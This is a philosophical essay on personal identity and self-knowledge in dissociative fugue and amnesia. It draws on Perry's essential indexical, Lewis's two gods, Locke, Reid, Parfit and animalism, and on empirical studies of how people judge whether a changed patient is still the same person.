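In *Frege on Demonstratives*, the American philosopher John Perry (1977) imagined an amnesiac called Rudolf Lingens who is lost in the library at Stanford University. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However many facts he learns about Rudolf Lingens and the building, he will not know who or where he is until he is ready to say "I am Rudolf Lingens" and to identify "this place" as aisle five on the sixth floor.

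A longer biography would not help. Even if it reported that Lingens had lost his memory and was wandering around the Stanford library, the reader would still have to realise that he himself was Lingens.

The nearest real parallel is Ansel Bourne, who under hypnosis spoke as Brown and said he had heard of Bourne. If the trance was genuine, he knew something about Bourne without knowing that he was Bourne.

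Perry also describes a madman, Heimson, who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson thinks "I wrote the *Treatise*", just as Hume might have done in 1775. Hume is right and Heimson is wrong, even if their states of mind are alike. Perry explains this by separating what a person thinks from the way he thinks it. Anyone can think that Hume wrote the *Treatise*, but only Hume can think this by thinking "I wrote the *Treatise*". Likewise, Lingens can read in a book that Lingens was born in a certain town, but reading this cannot make him think "I was born there".

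### Why "I" matters for action

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), Perry tells a story about following a trail of sugar around a supermarket. He was looking for the shopper with the torn sack, to tell them that they were making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Then he realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped to rearrange the sack in his own cart. His argument runs as follows:

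1. He believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and he kept walking.
2. He then came to believe what he would express as "I am making a mess", and he stopped. The new belief seems to explain why.
3. If a name replaces "I", the explanation fails. The belief that John Perry is making a mess would stop him only if he also believed "I am John Perry".
4. A description fails in the same way. If he thought of the culprit as the only bearded philosopher in the shop, he would still need to believe "I am that philosopher".
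5. No name or description can therefore do the work that "I" does in the explanation.

Perry calls "I" an essential indexical. Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", which refer to different things depending on who uses them, where and when. In Perry's similar example about place, a man who wrote a hiking guide stands beside a lake, unsure which of three lakes it is. He knows all the trails, but he can't use that knowledge until he knows which lake this is.

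Perry also notes that a person's description of himself can be wrong. If Perry had shaved off his beard and forgotten about it, his description of himself would not fit, but he would still be right that he was making a mess. Similarly, a fugue patient can think about himself even if he has no accurate description of himself or, like Brown, has a false one.

The supermarket example also shows why information alone may not lead a fugue patient to return home. If Brown had read a newspaper notice about the missing Ansel Bourne, he could have believed all of it and gone on selling confectionery, without realizing that he was Bourne.

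### The two gods

Lingens might seem simply not to have read enough. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, answers this with an example in which nobody is short of facts:

1. Two gods live in the same world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, while the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts.
2. Each god knows every proposition that is true in their world. A proposition, as Lewis uses the word, is a set of possible worlds, so believing one narrows down what kind of world one lives in.
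3. Neither god knows which of the two he is.
4. If one of them found out, he would know more than he did before.
5. But he already knew every true proposition, so what he would learn is not a proposition.

Lewis concludes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. If the god on the tallest mountain found out which god he was, he would ascribe to himself the property of living there. Heimson and Hume both ascribe to themselves the property of being Hume, but only Hume has it.

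Some philosophers would deny that the gods know everything. They think two worlds could match in every describable respect and differ only in which god lives on which mountain, so the gods would not know which of these worlds they inhabit. Lewis replies that even a god who knew which world was his would not know which of its two mountains he lived on.

The third step is the most open to doubt, because it is hard to imagine a being who knows so much and still doesn't know which being he is. Lewis suggests that the gods may see every part of their world equally well, and so may be unable to tell where they are looking from.

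Human patients always see the world from a particular point of view, and Lingens could use his to work out who he is. Lewis points out that books might convince him that exactly one person in the world is having the experiences he is now having, and that this person is Rudolf Lingens. To conclude that he is Lingens, he would also need a premise that he did not get from a book, namely that he is the one having these experiences. A patient who finds an identity card in his wallet reasons in much the same way, from "this wallet is mine" to "I am the man on the card".

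Lewis compares knowledge from books to a portable map, which has no dot to mark the reader's position. The map is correct, and the reader can use it once he finds out where he is.

### A sceptical reply

In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that "I" is not special in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* illustrates their objection with someone waiting at an airport for a man called Jones. The person waiting will signal to a passenger only if he believes the passenger is Jones. If he knows Jones by no other name, using a different name for Jones would not explain the signal, yet nobody would conclude that "Jones" is an essential word. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Cappelen and Dever hold that Perry has shown only that other terms cannot safely replace "I" in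 explanations of action.

This is a good objection to the supermarket argument, because replacement fails in the same way with ordinary names. It is less effective against the two gods argument, because the gods' ignorance does not depend on how anyone explains an action. Cappelen and Dever reject that argument too.

Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, still maintains that there are some in the sense he originally meant, but his claim is more modest than his critics' title suggests. In *On Knowing Who I Am*, Perry (2023) says he never claimed that thought and action always need indexicals. He gives the example of a newborn baby, who sucks at a nipple in front of it without using any word or thought like "I". His point was that traditional theories of belief have trouble explaining what indexicals contribute.

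If Cappelen and Dever are right, Lingens's problem is an ordinary one, like that of someone who has heard of the dean and has met Frank's neighbour but does not realise that they are the same man. Fugue would then not remove any special kind of self-knowledge. But Lingens would still have to learn that the man in the biography is the man reading it, so knowing the facts would still differ from knowing whom they concern.

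### Four things a patient can lose

"He doesn't know who he is" can describe four different losses:

| What is lost | How the loss shows | In fugue | When relatives supply the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name | The patient can't say what he is called | Often lost | Returns at once, as something he has been told |
| The facts | He can't say where he went to school or whether he is married | Severely reduced | Many return, but only those that other people know |
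| The link from the facts to himself | He knows of a person or event but not that it concerns him | Hard to tell, because doctors seldom test it separately | Usually returns, as a conclusion that could be wrong |
| The feeling that the past is his own | He accepts that something happened to him, but it seems to have happened to someone else | Missing for the years he can't remember | Often does not return |

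A patient can lose their name and still remember some facts about their life. P.N. could not give his real name, but he remembered his courier job and knew that it had been his.

It is harder to test whether a patient knows that a life history is his own. Interviewers at St Thomas' asked patients about their own schools and weddings. A patient who knew a great deal about Ansel Bourne, but not that he was Bourne, would have scored as badly as one who knew nothing. A doctor could tell these patients apart by asking "What do you know about Ansel Bourne?" before revealing that this is the patient's name.

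Most patients must have lost more than this link. If they had lost only the link, a patient would recover his past as soon as he learned his name, just as the hiker could use everything he knew once he recognised the lake. Kikuchi's patient did not recover at once, and some of the patients at St Thomas' relearned who they were but remained amnesic for months.

The clearest evidence that a person can lose the feeling of owning a memory but keep the memory is the case of R.B., described in *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity* (Klein and Nichols, 2012). R.B. was a 43-year-old engineer who injured his head when a car hit him while he was cycling. He knew his name and history and could recall scenes from his past at will, and other people confirmed that the events he recalled had happened. But when he remembered being at the beach with his family as a child, he said the scene did not feel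 like his own memory: "As if I was looking at a photo of someone else's vacation".

R.B. never doubted that these things had happened to him. He said he "owned" the fact that he had a degree from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but not his memories of studying there. Memories formed after the accident felt normal. He regained ownership of the older ones one at a time, in no order he could see, until after about eight months they all seemed to be his.

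This interpretation depends on how R.B. described his experience. In *Memory and mineness in personal identity*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argues that the interpretation is implausible. R.B. also compared remembering to imagining, so his memories may have lost some quality other than a sense of whose they were. However, he called the scenes from his student days vivid, so they were probably not simply faint.

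### What relatives can and cannot restore

Patients in a fugue usually lack the scenes as well as the feeling. If relatives describe a wedding to a patient, he will remember the description, not the wedding. Klein and Nichols cite a patient reported by Stuss and Guzman in 1988, who relearned his history after severe amnesia and said it seemed like stories that others had told him, which was how he had learned it. AC's relearned past felt unfamiliar in the same way.

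Even facts that a patient has not forgotten can lack this feeling. While JH was amnesic, he knew his name and knew that he himself had long been married, but he apparently did not feel that he had been a husband all along. The feeling seems to have returned with his memories, after six years in which his family could have told him whatever he wanted to know.

### What the patient still knows

Even a patient who has lost all four knows a good deal about himself. Perry illustrates this with a soldier, Elwood Fritchey, who loses his memory and his identity tags in battle. The hospital gives Elwood a list of the soldiers who fought there, with some facts about each, and he can't say which one he is. The staff have already ruled out the right name, because the army's records give the wrong eye colour. But when a nurse brings food, Elwood knows that he is hungry and that the food goes in his own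 mouth.

On Perry's account, people know who they are only relative to some set of candidates. Elwood can tell himself apart from the nurse but can't find himself on the list of soldiers. Even Perry, who can find himself in the phone book, couldn't find himself on a list of retired Stanford professors identified only by number. Everyone would fail with some list, but failing with names is serious because other people keep most of what they know about a person under that person's name. Someone who can't find himself among the names is cut off from nearly all of it.

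Elwood can also use "I" correctly. By the standard rule, "I" refers to whoever says it, and the speaker does not have to know anything else about that person. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined an amnesiac anaesthetised in a tank, unable to see, hear or feel anything, who could still wonder "How did I get into this mess?" She concluded that "I" does not refer to anything, because this person senses nothing that it could pick out. Gareth Evans replied that "I" works more like "here". A lost hiker can correctly say "it is cold here" without knowing where that place is.

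In 1968 the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker described a further protection, which he called immunity to error through misidentification. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person makes this error when he knows that something is true of one person and wrongly takes that person to be someone else. Someone in a tangle of bodies may see a broken arm and mistakenly think "my arm is broken". But if he feels a pain, he can't have noticed somebody else's pain and mistaken it for his own. He may still be wrong about other things, such as whether the sensation is pain or cold.

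Some philosophers doubt that there is anything here to explain. Cappelen and Dever, in *Understanding 'I'*, call it an "alleged phenomenon". Those who accept the phenomenon debate what explains it. Salje (2024), in *Remember me?*, considers judgements based on memory.

The protection depends on how a person knows something, so it does not cover what relatives tell a patient. If Elwood feels hungry and says "I am hungry", he cannot be wrong about who is hungry. If a visitor tells him that he grew up in Nebraska, the visitor may have mistaken him for another soldier, and he has no memories to check the claim against.

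Patients who can still talk do not seem to lose the word "I". When the shopkeeper in Norristown said "I", he meant himself, even though he was wrong about his own name. Thomas Hanna, who could not understand speech after his fall, presumably had to relearn the word along with the rest of his language.

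## Accounts that rest on memory or on the body

The shopkeeper in Norristown could use "I" correctly whether or not he was the same person as Ansel Bourne. Relatives sometimes say that a patient is no longer the same person, but they usually mean that he has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that someone can become a different sort of person only if he goes on existing. Philosophers who discuss identity over time ask whether he does, and what that depends on.

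### The same man and the same person

The English philosopher John Locke distinguished being the same man from being the same person in a chapter he added to *An essay concerning human understanding* in 1694. Philosophers still argue over his account. For Locke, a man is a living animal of a certain shape and stays the same man as long as the same life continues, just as a colt that grows into a horse remains the same animal although its matter changes. A person is a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself" at different times and places, and a person's identity extends back only as far as his consciousness of past thoughts and actions. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body, carrying the prince's memories, the resulting individual would be the same person as the prince but the same man as the cobbler.

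Locke then considers the objection that someone who loses his memories of part of his life "beyond a possibility of retrieving them" is surely still the person who did the things he has forgotten. Locke replies that he is still the same man. But if one man has separate consciousnesses at different times, with no access to each other, he is a different person at each time. Locke also imagines a body with one consciousness by day and another by night, and thinks the day-man and the night-man would be as distinct as Socrates and Plato. On this view, a patient who has lost his past for good is still the man his wife married, but he is a different person.

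That conclusion assumes that consciousness of the past is simply memory, which scholars dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* describes several other readings. Margaret Atherton takes a person to be a single centre of consciousness, which lasts much as an animal's life does. A fugue patient is awake and aware while he wanders, so on her reading he might be one person throughout. Kenneth Winkler and others think a person extends to whatever past acts he takes to be his own. This would exclude the forgotten years. It is unclear what it implies for R.B., the engineer who could recall his student days vividly but did not feel that the memories were his.

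### Lost memories and blocked memories

Locke's phrase about retrieval matters because many patients, such as P.N. and JH, do retrieve their pasts. If only a permanent loss of memory divides one person from another, neither man ever became someone else. But Locke also remarks that people often recover a memory after twenty years, and that if such remembering and forgetting alternated regularly by day and night, there would be two persons, which suggests that a temporary loss is enough.

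Locke's theory of memory doesn't settle the matter either. In an earlier chapter, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* quotes, he calls memory a storehouse but explains that he means this loosely. Ideas that someone is not thinking of "are actually no where", and having them in memory is only being able to revive them. But "able" has more than one meaning. A pianist with her wrist in plaster is able to play in the sense that she still has the skill, but she can't play today. A patient whose memories are blocked is able to remember his past only in that first sense, while a patient whose memories are gone isn't able to remember it at all.

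If identity depends on memory and blocked memories count, then whether a patient is still the person who left home depends on whether fugue blocks memories or erases them. Two patients could give the same answers to every question, yet only the one whose memories were blocked would still be the person who left home. A concealed information test can detect recognition that a patient does not report, so it would provide evidence about whether the patient is still that person.

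### Butler's objection and quasi-memory

Joseph Butler, in *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), objected that consciousness of being the same person "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute, personal identity". People can remember only their own experiences. Suppose someone wants to know whether Blott, who is alive now, is Clott, who lived earlier. On the memory view, the test is whether Blott remembers Clott's experiences. But if Blott is not Clott, he is not remembering them, however vivid the scene in his mind. The investigator must therefore already know whether Blott is Clott before he can use the test.

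Under what Shoemaker (1970) calls the "previous awareness condition", people directly remember only what they themselves observed or experienced. Philosophers who wanted to save the memory view replaced memory with quasi-memory, which is like memory but without this condition. As Roache (2006) explains, someone who quasi-remembers doing something can conclude only that somebody did it. Whether they did it themselves depends on further conditions, such as how the original experience caused the quasi-memory.

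This idea is useful for recovering patients. A man whose wife has described their wedding many times may begin to picture it. The picture is a quasi-memory of the right kind if it comes from the groom's experience that day through a record in the groom's brain, but not if it comes from his wife's description. An investigator could in principle trace the picture's cause without first assuming that the patient was the groom.

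Some philosophers think the repair fails. John McDowell has argued that the newer accounts remain open to an objection like Butler's, but *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) criticises his argument. Daniel Morgan thinks it is a mistake to suppose that anyone could have a memory-like relation to another person's past.

This debate has less bearing on fugue than it might seem, because the charge of circularity concerns the claim that memory is enough to make someone the same person. Anyone who says the fugue patient is a different person relies instead on the claim that memory is necessary, which is not circular.

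Butler had a separate argument against the claim that memory is necessary for personal identity. He held that forgetting an action cannot change the fact that a living being did it. Locke could agree that the same man did it and still ask whether the same person did. Butler needs to show that these are not separate questions, but his argument largely assumes it.

### Reid's brave officer

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made the best-known objection to the memory view in 1785. He imagined a boy who is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has forgotten the flogging. On the memory view, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general is the boy, because if *x* is *y* and *y* is *z*, then *x* is *z*. But the general cannot remember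 anything the boy did, so on the same view he is not the boy.

The usual repair is to count indirect links as well. The general remembers what he did as an officer, and as an officer he remembered being flogged as a boy, so a chain of overlapping memories connects the general to the boy. This handles most ordinary forgetting, because people lose memories gradually and each year's memories overlap with the next year's. But the chain needs a middle stage that the person later remembers and during which they remember the earlier one, and in a fugue the middle stage is the period when they can't remember their earlier life.

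### Before, during and after the fugue

Suppose a surveyor disappears, spends three weeks in another city unable to say who he is, and then recovers. Call him A before the fugue, B during it and C afterwards. B remembers nothing of A's life, while C remembers A's life but nothing of the three weeks.

| What counts as remembering | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what he can recall at the time | Different persons | Different persons | Same person |
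| Overlapping chains of what he can recall | Different persons | Different persons | Same person |
| Any memory in storage, even if it is blocked | Same person | Same person | Same person |

The first row is consistent, unlike Reid's story, but it is hard to believe. The surveyor would stop existing in March and start again in April, although Locke opens his chapter with the principle that one thing cannot have two beginnings of existence. B would be a person who began to exist already speaking English and lived for three weeks. A doctor who restored the surveyor's memory would end the existence of the patient who had asked for her help.

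Overlapping chains of memory don't connect B to A, because no stage remembers both. They would if even one old memory survived. P.N. could still recall his courier job during his amnesia, and presumably he could also recall it the week before. If remembering the courier makes him the same person as the courier at both times, then he is the same person before and during the amnesia. On this account, a patient who remembered a single afternoon would still be the same person, but would be someone new if he lost that memory too. A defender could require more than one memory, but it is hard to see why any particular number should decide whether someone still exists.

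The last row of the table gives a different result because of what happens in April. If C really remembers A's life, a record of it must have lasted through the three weeks. B therefore had the memories too, although he could not recall them. That makes B the same person as A, and therefore as C, even if the surveyor's brain stored nothing from the fugue. Any fugue that ends in genuine recovery would then involve only one person. JH's recovery in 2011 would be evidence that he had been the same person throughout the previous six years.

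If the memories are permanently lost, no stored memories remain to count toward identity. A patient who had lost all of them would be a new person in every row of the table, however long he lived and however much his family taught him about the earlier person.

Counting blocked memories gives a more believable answer but abandons much of Locke's reason for caring about memory. He thought a person is concerned with past acts, and answerable for them, because he can recognise them as his own. B can't recognise anything A did as his own. For now, a record in his brain is no more use to him than a diary he has never found. If an unused physical record is enough for identity, a memory view begins to resemble the view that identity depends on the brain or body.

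Sleep causes a similar problem. Nobody can later recall dreamless sleep, so on the simple memory view nobody exists during it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a broader replacement, psychological continuity, in which later mental states depend on earlier ones through a chain of causes. Beliefs and preferences, which last through sleep, count as well as memories. B has kept A's language and much of his general knowledge, so this view can treat them as one person without appealing to blocked memories. If character also persists, it may be another link between them.

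### The living body

Other philosophers think that psychology is irrelevant to whether someone continues to exist. In the 1950s Bernard Williams discussed a man called Charlie who loses his memories and then seems to remember the life of Guy Fawkes. Williams favoured the view that the man is still Charlie, because he has Charlie's body, rather than Guy Fawkes brought back to life. Eric Olson defended a related view in *The Human Animal* (1997). He supports animalism, which holds that each human person is a biological organism. Most animalists think an organism continues through physical processes alone. The surveyor's organism ate, slept and walked throughout the three weeks, so on this view he survived the fugue and would have done so even if his memory had never returned.

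Animalists have an argument against memory views that works especially well for fugue:

1. While the surveyor wanders the city, a healthy human organism is walking in his shoes, and it seems able to think.
2. That organism existed before the fugue.
3. On the simple memory view, B did not exist before the fugue.
4. B is therefore not the organism, and two thinkers in the same shoes are wondering who they are.

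Some opponents reply that organisms do not think, which is hard to defend because the organism has a working brain and behaves just as a thinking being would. Others accept that it thinks but use the word "person" only for beings that continue through psychological links, and say that "I" always refers to a person. The organism's thought "I am lost" would then be about B, not the organism. This avoids the confusion over who is speaking but still leaves two thinkers.

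The usual objection to the bodily view involves a brain transplant. If surgeons moved the surveyor's brain into another body, the recipient would remember the surveyor's life and believe he was the surveyor. Most animalists have to say that the surveyor stayed behind without a brain. Many people find this unbelievable, and animalists generally admit that the objection has some force.

For fugue, the more serious worry is that the bodily view may not capture what people want when they want to survive. On that view, a person can survive in a permanent vegetative state, with no mental life. Someone facing permanent memory loss would get little comfort from hearing that his organism would carry on, and might care more about whether anyone would remember his children. Some philosophers conclude that being the same individual is not what matters in survival, and that people should care about psychological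 links to the future instead.

That conclusion goes too far for fugue. Suppose the surveyor learns on Monday that on Friday he will be in a fugue and a dentist will pull one of his teeth without anaesthetic. He would probably dread it, even though he won't remember his name at the time or the pain afterwards. Williams used a similar example in 1970, with torture instead of dentistry. The dread is some evidence that people expect to be there during the amnesia, though it could also be a habit that ignores the unusual circumstances. People seem to fear pain that their body will undergo even if they will have lost their memories by then, but much of what they value in family life and work depends on memory. A fugue can take away much of what makes survival worth having without ending the person's existence.

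### Responsibility for forgotten acts

Locke called "person" a forensic term, one used to decide who deserves reward or punishment. He thought punishing a man for something he could never be conscious of having done would be like punishing one twin for what the other did. If a patient commits a crime during a fugue and recovers with no memory of it, the recovered man would be like the innocent twin. The same reasoning would release a patient, while the fugue lasts, from debts he took on before it.

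Locke did not expect courts to work this way. He noted that they punish a man for what he did when drunk, even if he remembers none of it. He thought this just, because a court can prove what the man did but can't reliably tell whether he has really forgotten it. Locke left exact justice to the Day of Judgement, when everyone's secrets would be known.

*Kirkland v. State* (1983), from the Court of Appeals of Georgia, is one of the few court decisions about acts in a supposed fugue. In the summer of 1981, Phyllis Sharon Kirkland robbed two banks at gunpoint, wearing a wig and large sunglasses. Police caught her after the second robbery with the money and her two small children in the car. The trial judge accepted that she had a multiple personality disorder "properly diagnosed as psychogenic fugue", an older name for dissociative fugue, and found her guilty but mentally ill. She appealed,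 arguing that she should have been found not guilty by reason of insanity.

The Court of Appeals of Georgia upheld the verdict. It judged her by her state of mind during the robberies, and agreed with the trial judge that whichever personality was in control had acted deliberately and known it was wrong. The judges refused to "parcel criminal accountability out among the various inhabitants of the mind". They also said that amnesia is no excuse if other evidence shows the defendant acted with criminal intent. They relied on an Ohio case in which the court remarked that there was "only one person driving the car" when a woman's second personality had supposedly driven drunk.

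Locke, by contrast, defended punishment for forgotten acts because courts cannot verify the forgetting. The Georgia judges did not need to doubt Kirkland's diagnosis, because they treated her as one defendant whatever her mind contained. In effect, they used the body to decide whom to try and the state of mind during the act to decide whether she was guilty. Their approach also weakens Locke's argument that the law treats a man as two persons because it does not punish the sane man for what he did when mad. The law can excuse the madman because he did not understand what he was doing, without supposing that he was somebody else.

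In *Kirby v. State*, a later defendant with a similar defence argued before the Court of Appeals of Georgia that advances in the study of multiple personality had made the Kirkland decision obsolete. The court did not accept this argument.

Kirkland's case is a poor test of what courts should do about a genuine fugue. The psychiatrists could barely explain how her condition differed from multiple personality, and the judges treated the two as the same for legal purposes. She also had a motive, since she told the police she and her husband owed about $20,000. Within hours of her arrest, she confessed to both robberies and showed the sheriff where she had thrown away her disguise. At that point she remembered what she had done, so even Locke would have held her responsible.

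## Accounts that rest on character or life story

A woman whose husband has forgotten their wedding may still say that he is himself, because he teases the children as he always did and can't bear to leave a bill unpaid. She is relying on his character. The Earl of Shaftesbury defended this way of thinking in 1698: "If I carry that with me 'tis I; all is well." According to Klein (2013), "that" refers to Shaftesbury's overall outlook and character.

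Ordinary forgetting supports the view, since most people have forgotten nearly everything they did on any given day ten years ago, yet their friends still regard them as the same people. Klein and Nichols suggest that knowing one's own traits may sustain the feeling of being a continuing person when memory fails. They cite a patient, described in 1936, who could hold a thought for only about a second but reportedly still felt like one continuous person. That feeling could be mistaken, so it is weak evidence that character keeps a person in existence.

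### Parfit's connections

The British philosopher Derek Parfit counted character alongside memory. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, lists three "direct" psychological relations:

- between an experience and a later memory of it;
- between an intention and the later action that carries it out;
- between different expressions of a lasting character trait.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit added beliefs and desires that a person keeps over time. Connectedness consists of these direct relations, and it comes in degrees. A woman of 50 may have many connections to herself at 45 and only a few to herself at ten.

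Connectedness therefore cannot be identity, as Nichols explains. In Reid's story, the old general has many connections to the young officer, and the officer has many to the boy, but the general may have hardly any to the boy. Parfit defined a second relation, continuity, as an overlapping chain of strong connections, which can link the general to the boy. Roughly, he counted connections from one day to the next as strong if there were at least half as many as nearly everyone has.

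This account gives a different view of the surveyor who disappeared for three weeks. A is the man before the fugue, B the man during it, and C the man who recovers. Suppose his temperament stays the same throughout, which may not be true of every patient.

| Type of link | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories of events | None that B can recall | None that C can recall | Many |
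| Intentions | B carries out none of A's plans | Few or none | C can take up A's plans again |
| Beliefs about the world | Most | Most | Most |
| Character traits | Most | Most | Most |

Beliefs and traits can link all three stages, even if the lost memories never return. If A was patient with rude clients and B is patient with a rude hotel clerk, the same lasting trait connects them, although B has never heard of A.

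Whether the connections are strong enough depends on how much weight each one gets. A patient who can still speak and reason has kept thousands of beliefs, so if each counts equally, nearly every fugue patient has strong enough connections. Parfit wanted to give more weight to connections distinctive of the person. The surveyor's dry humour would then matter more than his knowledge that Paris is in France, and the answer would depend much more on whether his character had lasted. Mary Reynolds, who reportedly became cheerful and had to learn to read again, might not have strong enough connections on this view.

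Parfit concluded that identity is all-or-nothing in its logic, but that the facts behind it are a matter of degree. On this view, nobody has to decide whether the surveyor stopped existing in March, because it is enough to say that B is less closely connected to A than people usually are to themselves three weeks earlier. But some practical questions need a yes or no answer, such as whether the surveyor's wife is still married to the man in the other city.

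### Which changes people think matter most

Parfit's account leaves open how much character should count compared with memory. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) used five online studies of Americans to investigate what the public thinks.

In the first study, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Each person read one of five endings, then rated the statement that the recipient is still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average rating was 2.3 when Jim was mentally unchanged, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his desires or all memories from before the accident, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience.

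The amnesia ending closely resembles the popular picture of fugue because Jim otherwise thinks and acts as he did before. The neutral point was 4, so people on average leaned slightly towards saying that he was still Jim.

In two other studies, participants rated how much particular changes would alter a person, from 0% to 100%. In one, they considered a pill that removed a single trait. In the other, they imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and finding that he had changed.

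| What changed | Pill (209 people) | Old friend (79 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 61% | 62% |
| Other personality traits | 52% | 45% |
| Memories | 39% | 36% |
| Desires and preferences | 40% | 31% |
| Perception | 38% | 30% |

The other two studies, about souls that move to new bodies, gave similar results. Of 118 people asked which traits would survive reincarnation, 89% chose honesty over the non-moral trait paired with it, while only 6% chose messiness over the moral trait paired with it.

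These averages depend partly on which items the researchers put in each category. The moral items in the pill study included psychopathy and paedophilia, while the memory items included knowing how to ride a bicycle (20%) and cherished memories of time with one's parents (53%). Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, higher than most of the moral items. A fugue patient who is as honest as ever but doesn't know his wife has therefore lost something that people consider very important.

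Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then surveyed 248 family members, mostly spouses, of patients with degenerative brain diseases. They recruited the relatives through online support groups. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, which typically damages memory, and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people callous or dishonest. The other 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Each relative rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits and 15 other traits. The relatives also answered four questions about identity, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

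Perceived identity changed most in frontotemporal dementia and least in ALS. Strohminger and Nichols estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted the identity ratings when the others stayed the same. The estimates were 0.73 for moral change, 0.15 for problems with language and −0.03 for memory loss, where 0 means no relationship.

The result for memory may be too low. The main analysis measured memory loss with a single rating but moral change with 15, and a single rating is usually less reliable, which tends to hide a real relationship. When the researchers analysed the Alzheimer's group separately, using five memory questions, the figure rose to 0.28. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.097), but it isn't good evidence of no effect. The same relatives supplied both sets of ratings, so someone who felt that a husband had become a stranger may have judged his morals more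 harshly.

Dementia also differs from fugue because it develops over years and usually damages much more than memory. Nobody has given these questions to the families of fugue patients. Strohminger and Nichols themselves suggest that memory may matter more to the person who loses it than to other people.

### A changed person or a different person

People who deny that the patient is still Jim may mean only that he has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes qualitative identity (having the same properties) from numerical identity (being one and the same thing). In *Nothing Personal* (2018), Starmans and Bloom argued that many experiments on identity had failed to separate the two. De Freitas and co-authors (2018) replied that people seem to regard moral goodness as what defines a person, so that eliminating it eliminates the person.

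In *One—But Not the Same*, Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues tested this by adding a question to Jim's story. They reworded the story's three versions to avoid implying that the patient after surgery was the earlier Jim. They then gave each of 183 participants one version and asked how many people it described, apart from the doctors. The table leaves out 12 participants who answered three or more.

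| The patient after surgery | Average rating of "He is still Jim" (1 = strongly agree, 7 = strongly disagree) | Counted one person |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.9 | 86% |
| No memories | 2.7 | 91% |
| No moral conscience | 3.2 | 93% |

Losing memory or conscience made people less willing to call him Jim, but did not lead them to count a second person. They overwhelmingly agreed that the patient had been born in Chicago, where Jim grew up. The difference between the effects of losing memory and losing conscience was smaller than in the original study and not statistically significant.

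Strohminger and Nichols have since reached a similar conclusion about moral change. With Vilius Dranseika, they ran a study in Lithuanian, which has separate expressions for the two kinds of identity. According to INCET's *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika*, participants thought a person whose morals had changed was greatly changed but numerically the same person.

A follower of Locke could still object to the counting question, because someone asked how many people are in a story may count human beings, and Locke agreed that there is only one man. No survey can establish what makes someone the same person, since the public could be wrong. But these results support the view that relatives who call a patient a different person usually mean that he has changed.

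### Stories and commitments

In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), the American philosopher Marya Schechtman argues that identity concerns which actions, experiences and values are truly a person's own, as well as whether that person still exists. She holds that people make these actions, experiences and values their own by understanding them as parts of one unfolding life. They needn't tell this life story aloud, but they must be able to explain, at least roughly, why they do and feel what they do, and the story must fit the basic facts that other people can observe.

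The surveyor fails the first condition during his fugue. He may notice his wedding ring and be unable to say whom he married or why he still wears it. A. J. Brown had the outline of a story, with a name and a trade, but it conflicted with the facts about Ansel Bourne. On Schechtman's view, something important is missing in both cases even if the man's temperament is intact. A father may still be patient but have lost his plans for his children, because he no longer knows he has children.

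Schechtman's view can seem too demanding, because infants and people with advanced dementia have little or no story of their lives. The British philosopher Galen Strawson says that some healthy adults, himself included, don't experience life as a story either. In *Staying Alive* (2014), Schechtman made survival depend less on a person's own story and more on the life that people share with others. Her later view suits fugue better, because the surveyor still has a place in his family's lives while they search for him, whether or not he knows it.

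### The objections about R.B.

A person can also have an accurate life story that doesn't feel like his own, as R.B., the injured engineer, did. Yet he told his interviewer he had "no identity problem". Klein and Nichols use his case to argue against Reid, who thought that nobody could remember an event without being convinced that he had been there. In their view, his case shows that this conviction is a separate part of memory, which can fail while the rest still works.

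Klein and Nichols also use R.B. to answer Schechtman's 1990 argument against quasi-memory, an apparent memory that leaves open whose experience it was. She argued that quasi-memory could not serve the purpose philosophers had for it, because it would either be a delusion or already include the assumption that the person remembering was the person who had the experience. R.B.'s scene of his family at the beach was not a delusion, because other people confirmed it. Klein and Nichols argue that the scene also did not present the child on the beach as R.B. himself, and he had to work out that the child was him.

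In *Memory and mineness in personal identity*, Rebecca Roache points out an ambiguity in R.B.'s remark that the scene "was not my memory". He could have meant that it was not *his* memory, or that it did not feel like a *memory*. His comparisons with imagining fit the second reading. Roache adds that memory could not always lack the feeling of remembering, because people need some way to distinguish what happened from what they have imagined.

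Klein (2016), in *Lost feeling of ownership of one's mental states*, replied with further quotations, including R.B.'s remark, "I feel like I'm watching a movie about me that I didn't make." Klein also argued that Roache's reading would require a lifetime of imaginings to turn into memories within months. This objection misses Roache's point, because she thinks they were memories all along and only felt like imaginings.

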